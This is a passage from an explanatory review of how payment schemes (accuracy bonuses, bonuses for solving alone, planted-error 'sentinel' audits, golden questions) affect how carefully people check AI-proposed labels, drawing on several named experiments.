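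Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on whether people answered correctly, how much probability they gave to the right answer, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The main results don't compare the two groups' descriptions, so they can't show whether the bonus made people describe their strategies more honestly or in more detail.

Nobody earned the £6 bonus. To calculate the bonuses, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations one at a time and told it to imitate the person's strategy on a new question. Without the conversations, it got 75% of the 72 new questions right. The best participant's conversations raised this to 84.9%, just short of the target. The bonus may have been too hard to win to influence participants much, like the 80% threshold in Jain and colleagues' study.

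The payment calculation used the conversations and final answers, not the participants' written accounts of their strategies. Participants therefore earned no more for a truthful account than for a false one, although they had reason to think that their accounts would affect their pay.

Using the written accounts wouldn't have made the bonus a test of honesty. A reviewer who guessed could write, "I compared the company name, the year and the units with the table," and earn the bonus if an AI became more accurate by following those steps. A reviewer who truthfully wrote "I guessed" would earn nothing. The false account would be worth paying for if the employer only wanted good instructions for an AI, but it would mislead an employer who wanted to know why people miss errors.

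Success can also have little to do with the method. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations after which people answered correctly even though GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer this time. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. The participant who came closest to the bonus held unusually long conversations, which the researchers think helped mainly by giving the AI more chances to change its answer.

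In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid for explanations directly. They hired freelancers to research 48 questions online after seeing GPT-4's answers. The first 67 people to finish earned $840 each, plus $100 if they briefly explained how they had reached each conclusion. This bonus, about $2 per explanation, rewarded people for giving a reason whether or not it was true. But participants also recorded their screens, so the researchers could have compared what people said with what they did.

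Even a truthful explanation might not have revealed the real problem. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone affected by it could honestly say, "I researched the answer and found support for it." The next 39 people, who had to explain their answers and could earn $15 for each right one, also became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

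### Pay and stated reasons in the same experiment

None of these experiments both varied reviewers' pay and checked whether their stated reasons for accepting an AI's labels were true. Recchia and colleagues varied what people knew about a bonus but didn't test whether their accounts were true. Ren compared students' stated reliance on ChatGPT with their answers, but everyone received the same kind of reward. Beck and colleagues varied the bonus in a real checking task but measured missed errors, not explanations.

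Kuruvila and colleagues have registered a trial that should come closer to answering this, because it will vary pay, ask participants about their AI use, and record signs of that use in their behaviour. It could show whether people who earn more are more honest about using a chatbot, but not whether they are honest about why they accepted a wrong label.

To test this, researchers could plant wrong labels and put each source table behind a link, so that they could see who opened it. They would randomly assign people to a flat fee or an accuracy bonus, and promise half of each group that their explanations could not affect their pay. Right after each planted error, they would ask whether the person had opened the table and which row they had used. They could then count how many people claimed to have checked a table they never opened, and see whether the bonus or the promise changed that number.

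## Which payment schemes make careful checking worth the reviewer's while?

Even if an employer can't find out why reviewers miss errors, it can change how much they earn by looking for them. An ordinary accuracy bonus does this poorly because most of the money goes to labels that the AI already got right. Researchers have proposed instead paying reviewers for items they solve on their own, for catching errors the employer planted, or for passing a test hidden among the ordinary items.

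Planting errors is in theory the cheapest of these schemes, and its bonuses need not grow as the AI improves, but researchers have tried it only in simulation. When real people were offered a bonus for solving items on their own, they worked differently, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and some collected the bonus even though they had copied the AI.

### A bonus for solving images alone

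Holstein and colleagues tested their theory of effort and reward on 180 people from Prolific, 60 under each of three payment schemes. Everyone had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed each photograph with the AI's label and confidence level. Participants could accept the label or choose to classify the image themselves on a second screen, which showed all 16 categories and hid the AI's label.

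The AI was right about roughly half of the images. The researchers had picked ten on which it did better than people, ten on which people did better, and ten on which the two were about equal. Each scheme paid at most £1.80:

- The standard scheme paid 6p for each right label, whoever produced it.
- The fixed bonus scheme paid 3p for each right label and another 3p if the participant had solved the image alone.
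- The targeted bonus scheme also paid 3p for each right label. It added 6p for solving an image alone, but only on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

Holstein and colleagues set the fixed bonus by comparing two simple strategies. They assumed that solving an image takes 20 seconds, so someone who solves every image finishes 15 in five minutes and gets half of them right. Someone who accepts every label finishes all 30 and also gets half right. The first person has half as many right answers, so each of those answers must pay twice as much for the two to earn the same.

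| | Standard | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's label accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI's label accepted, images where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| AI's label accepted, images where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, images where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
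| Images finished in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The second row is the closest measure of overreliance, because the researchers' choice of images implies that the AI was wrong about all ten in that group. On those images, the targeted bonus cut acceptance of the AI's labels from 22% to 13%. The much larger fall across all images is less impressive, because both bonuses also reduced acceptance on images where the AI was more accurate than people.

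The overall acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. The analysis gave extra weight to people who always or never accepted the AI's label, which probably explains why the overall rate for the fixed bonus, 13%, is lower than the rate for any of the three groups of images. A plain average of the three groups gives 48% for the standard scheme, 21% for the fixed bonus and 33% for the targeted one. By either calculation, both bonuses made people accept far fewer labels.

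The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report both differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, chance would often produce a difference of that size. The gain of seven percentage points on the images where people do better is still only a quarter of a standard deviation, so it needs confirmation too.

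The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Each person produced about 16 correct labels under the standard scheme, 17 with the fixed bonus and 15 with the targeted one, calculated by multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished. People with the targeted bonus reported a higher mental load, which statistically accounted for about a quarter of the fall in images finished. An employer who needs accurate labels may accept slower work, but should weigh the extra time against the gain in accuracy.

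### What a bonus for solving alone rewards

Under the fixed bonus, a participant who agreed with the AI could earn 3p by accepting its label, or 6p by clicking through to the second screen and choosing the same label there. Participants chose to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer 45% of the time under the fixed bonus, 32% under the targeted bonus and 17% under the standard scheme.

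Many of these matches must have been honest, because a person who recognises the object will choose the same label as the AI when the AI is right. People with the fixed bonus also solved more images, which gave them more chances to match. But some participants described matching the AI for the money. One wrote that when the AI agreed with them, they would "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment".

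The bonus rewards people for setting the AI's label aside, even when the label is right. A reviewer who checks a correct label against the evidence and accepts it has done what the employer wants but gets no bonus, while a reviewer who sets the same label aside and then copies it gets one. A bonus for finding errors would pay reviewers only for replacing a wrong label with the right one, so copying would earn nothing.

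In Holstein and colleagues' theory, the bonus that exactly makes up for the effort of solving an item is the effort cost divided by the person's chance of being right. For someone who is right 80% of the time and values the effort at 1p, that is 1.25p. With a bonus of 3p on top of a 3p reward, the same person expects 3.8p from solving an item, after subtracting the effort, and at most 3p from accepting the AI's label. They should therefore solve every item, even if the AI is never wrong.

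The targeted bonus avoids much of this waste by paying nothing extra in cases where the AI is confident. But like letting the AI decide those cases alone, it gives nobody a new reason to look for the AI's errors in them.

### Planting errors and paying for each catch

Yin and colleagues propose a scheme that does reward finding errors, including among labels that are nearly always right. They call it *sentinel auditing*, and it works like this:

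1. The employer sets aside some items whose right answers it already knows.
2. It mixes them at random with the ordinary items and puts a wrong label on each, as if the AI had proposed it. These are *sentinel items*.
3. It tells reviewers how common the sentinels are and what a catch is worth, but not which items they are.
4. It pays a bonus for each sentinel that ends up with the right label, and leaves the sentinels out of the final results.

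An employer who can't alter the AI's output can instead add items the AI is known to get wrong. Yin and colleagues consider this second best, because it may change the mix of items reviewers see.

Reviewers can't tell which items are sentinels, so they have to decide how carefully to check before they know whether a catch will pay. More effort raises the chance of catching a sentinel, and a rational reviewer keeps adding effort until the extra bonus they expect no longer covers the extra work. Where they stop depends on how common sentinels are, how large the bonus is and how difficult the check is. It doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, because ordinary items earn no bonus. On this basis, Yin and colleagues guarantee that the scheme can sustain a minimum level of effort at a limited cost, however accurate the AI becomes.

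Suppose that 5% of items are sentinels, a check takes one cent's worth of effort, and a check catches 80% of wrong labels. Checking an item then has a 4% chance of earning a bonus (5% × 80%), so a bonus of 25 cents is just enough to cover the effort. The employer pays an average of one cent per item in bonuses. The table compares this scheme with an accuracy bonus just large enough to make the same check worthwhile.

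| AI's error rate | Accuracy bonuses for 1,000 items | Sentinel bonuses for 1,000 items | Real errors caught among the 950 ordinary items | Sentinel bonuses per real error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122.50 | $10 | 76 | 13 cents |
| 1% | $1,247.50 | $10 | 7.6 | $1.32 |
| 0.1% | $12,497.50 | $10 | 0.76 | $13.16 |

When the AI is good, the employer saves a lot by no longer paying for labels that were right from the start. But the last column still rises tenfold each time errors become ten times rarer. Sentinels make continued checking affordable, though the employer must still decide whether one more corrected label is worth $13.

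For a half-minute check worth ten cents, the bonus has to be $2.50, and the average cost is ten cents per item. Making 10% of the items sentinels, which have known answers, would halve the bonus without changing the average cost. But the employer would need twice as many sentinels, and reviewers would spend twice as much time on items that add nothing to the dataset.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated reviewers. One simulation used a Pew survey about messages from the candidates after the 2020 American election, and another used data on protein structure. Both involved estimating a quantity from a mix of AI predictions and human labels on a fixed budget. The scheme reached the same precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the proteins.

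Those savings also depend on a method for choosing which items to send to people, so they did not come from sentinels alone. More importantly, the simulations show only what the scheme would save if reviewers made exactly the effort the theory prescribes. Beck and colleagues' study suggests that people often don't, since its reviewers caught most of the AI's errors when, according to the theory, they had no reason to look.

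### How sentinels can fail

Sentinels have to look like ordinary items. If the planted labels are absurd, reviewers can catch many of them at a glance and skip the real check. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the sentinels with an effortless glance and 80% with a careful check. Careful checking then adds only 40 percentage points to the chance of a catch, so the bonus has to be 50 cents and the cost doubles to two cents per item.

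The planted errors also need to resemble the AI's real ones. Reviewers in Beck and colleagues' study were much better at catching wrong digits than errors that required understanding the rules. An employer who planted only wrong digits would be paying reviewers to compare digits, and they might learn to ignore the rules.

Reviewers must also believe that the sentinels exist. In Yin and colleagues' model, reviewers know the true rate, but a real employer can only announce it. Reviewers who expect one sentinel in a hundred items, when there are really five, need a bonus of $1.25 before checking seems worthwhile. The employer would then pay five cents per item instead of one. Paying promptly for the first few catches might convince reviewers, but it would also show them what a sentinel looks like.

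Finally, reviewers have to lose money when they change a right label. This problem does not arise in Yin and colleagues' model, where reviewers never spoil a right label. In a job with only two possible labels, a reviewer who reverses all 1,000 labels without reading anything catches all 50 sentinels and earns $12.50, while a careful reviewer earns $10. The employer can prevent this by adding 50 gold items with right labels and deducting 25 cents for each one the reviewer changes, so reversing everything earns nothing. The problem is smaller when there are many possible labels, because a reviewer who changes labels blindly will rarely pick the right one.

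### Which test questions tell careful reviewers from careless ones?

Sentinel auditing pays for each catch. An employer can also pay a single bonus to each reviewer who does well enough on a hidden test. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) design such a contract for people who pick the better of two chatbot responses. The company places gold items, called *golden questions*, among the others. It estimates each annotator's commitment from their answers to these questions and adds a bonus to their base pay if the estimate passes a statistical test.

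A longer test is more reliable, but Liu and colleagues prove that reliability improves more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest. If careful annotators are almost certain to pass, they can put in less effort until passing is only likely, and some results then depend on luck. Even under the best contract, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of golden questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. If annotators did not adjust their effort, the variance would fall exponentially.

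The theory also suggests that the questions should have certain answers, because a question on which careful people disagree can't expose a careless one, and that they should look like the rest of the job, so that people answer them with their usual care. To find candidates, Liu and colleagues have an AI model estimate which of two responses people would prefer, then choose the pairs about which it is most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with the recorded human preference for more than 90% of these pairs. They recommend that experts then check the selection.

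An experiment with 90 people on Prolific compared two kinds of golden question. Each person judged which of two responses was safer in nine cases, two of which were golden questions. For half of the participants, the golden questions looked like all the others, and for the rest they included an instruction, such as to select the second response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both golden questions right.

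| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven, people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the two groups better, by 11 percentage points compared with 7. But there were only seven other questions, so 11 points is less than one question per person. The researchers also give no test of whether the two gaps differ. Both groups had the same bonus, so the experiment is about identifying good annotators and can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful.

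Two questions are also too few to decide who deserves a bonus. Someone who is right 92% of the time has about an 85% chance of answering both correctly, and someone who is right 81% of the time has about a 66% chance. If the test had 20 questions and required 18 right answers, the first person would have about a 79% chance of passing and the second about 24%. Liu and colleagues recommend using from a few tens of questions to a hundred.

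To work for label review, this contract would need wrong labels on at least some of the golden questions, which would make them sentinels. The participants saw no AI labels, but reviewers do, and an AI's label is usually right on questions where it is certain. Without the wrong labels, a reviewer who accepted everything would pass the test.

### When targets become more common

Planting errors raises the share of wrong labels that reviewers see, which might itself affect how many they notice. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare than when it is common, a pattern known as the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images.

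The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed *blasts*, which are cancerous. The platform wanted labels for two thirds of the pictures, and 20% of those showed blasts. The other third were feedback items, on which participants learned the right answer after responding. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback items for some participants and 50% for others. Half of the participants answered yes or no, and the rest gave a probability.

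When 20% of the feedback items were blasts, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the pictures to be labelled and mistook 10% to 15% of the other cells for blasts. When 50% of the feedback items were blasts, they missed fewer blasts but mistook more of the other cells for them. The pictures to be labelled were equally likely to show blasts in both cases, and the prizes were the same.

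Money may still have contributed to the change. A participant's place in the contest depended on the feedback items, so when half of them were blasts, answering "blast" in a doubtful case was more likely to improve their score. Epping and colleagues can't distinguish this sensible response from a change in how people see or search. In an earlier experiment they reanalysed, students who received only course credit also missed more blasts when blasts were rarer, which suggests that the effect doesn't require prizes. But those students knew how common blasts were, so they too had a good reason to adjust their answers.

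If reviewers respond to planted errors in the same way, they will catch more of the AI's mistakes but also reject more of its correct labels. When most of the AI's labels are correct, even a small rise in false rejections can lower accuracy more than the extra catches raise it, which is another reason to penalize false rejections.

Hiring more people doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the reanalysed experiment, students missed 51% of the blasts when only one cell in ten was a blast, and majority votes missed even more as the number of voters grew. Correcting the answers afterwards worked better. On DiagnosUs, with blasts at 20% of the feedback items, averaging nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts. When the researchers instead used answers given as probabilities and adjusted them to fit the known results on the feedback items, first for each person and then for the group, misses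 fell to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. This didn't require larger prizes.

### Making correction as easy as acceptance

Employers can also make labels easier to correct instead of paying more for corrections. In the photograph experiment, accepting a label finished the item, while rejecting it led to another screen. Beck and colleagues' reviewers likewise missed more errors when they had to type the right figure. If the likely alternatives appeared beside the AI's label, reviewers could choose any of them with one click, and there would be no separate "solving" step to perform just to collect a bonus.

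Making errors easier to correct would also make sentinels cheaper. The 25-cent bonus calculated earlier covers only the effort of looking. Suppose correcting an error takes another 30 seconds, worth ten cents, and reviewers must correct both real and planted errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the smallest bonus that covers the work rises from 25 to 54 cents. At an error rate of 1%, it is about 37 cents. The guarantee that pay need not depend on the AI's accuracy therefore holds only if corrections take no extra work. Otherwise, a less accurate AI requires a larger bonus.

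With the original 25 cents and an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, reviewers would even have a reason not to report errors they had already found. Only about a third of the wrong labels they noticed would be sentinels, so reporting an error would earn them less than nine cents on average but take ten cents' worth of typing.

One-click correction also makes careless changes easier. When Beck and colleagues let reviewers flag a figure without correcting it, the reviewers rejected more right figures as well as more wrong ones. Neither Beck and colleagues nor Holstein and colleagues tested a layout in which replacing a label is as quick as accepting it, so we don't know how that change compares with a bonus. The new layout would at least cost the employer nothing for labels that are already right, and it would not reduce what reviewers earn.

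### What reviewers earn

Sentinel auditing saves the employer money partly by paying reviewers less. An accuracy bonus large enough to keep them checking an accurate AI's labels pays them far more than their effort is worth. Sentinel bonuses can cover only that effort, so a fair wage has to come from the base pay, as Prolific already requires.

Luck also has more effect on pay. If each item has a 5% chance of being a sentinel, a reviewer who checks 40 items has a 13% chance of seeing none, and would earn no bonus however careful they were. Placing exactly two sentinels in every batch of 40 would be fairer, provided that reviewers don't learn of their catches until the end, since otherwise they could stop checking after the second. Luck affects a hidden test too. On the 20-question version, even the person who is right 92% of the time would lose the bonus about one time in five. People who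 dislike risk will want higher average pay to make up for the uncertainty.

Pay in the DiagnosUs contests depended far more on chance and competition. Participants had to label at least 200 pictures to qualify. First place paid $30, the top twelve shared $125, and everyone else received nothing for the labels they gave the platform.

Schemes with the same maximum can also pay very different amounts for the same work. Someone who accepted all of the AI's labels in the photograph experiment would have earned about 90p under the standard scheme and 45p under either of the others, on top of the £1 that everyone received. The bonuses are meant to have this effect, but they also reduce pay for people who can't solve images quickly. Average pay across the three schemes was £1.81 for a session that typically took 12 minutes, or about £9 an hour. Holstein and colleagues warn that such bonuses may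 disadvantage people with less experience or confidence. They recommend that employers explain when a bonus is available and give workers a say in how much extra mental effort is acceptable for the money.
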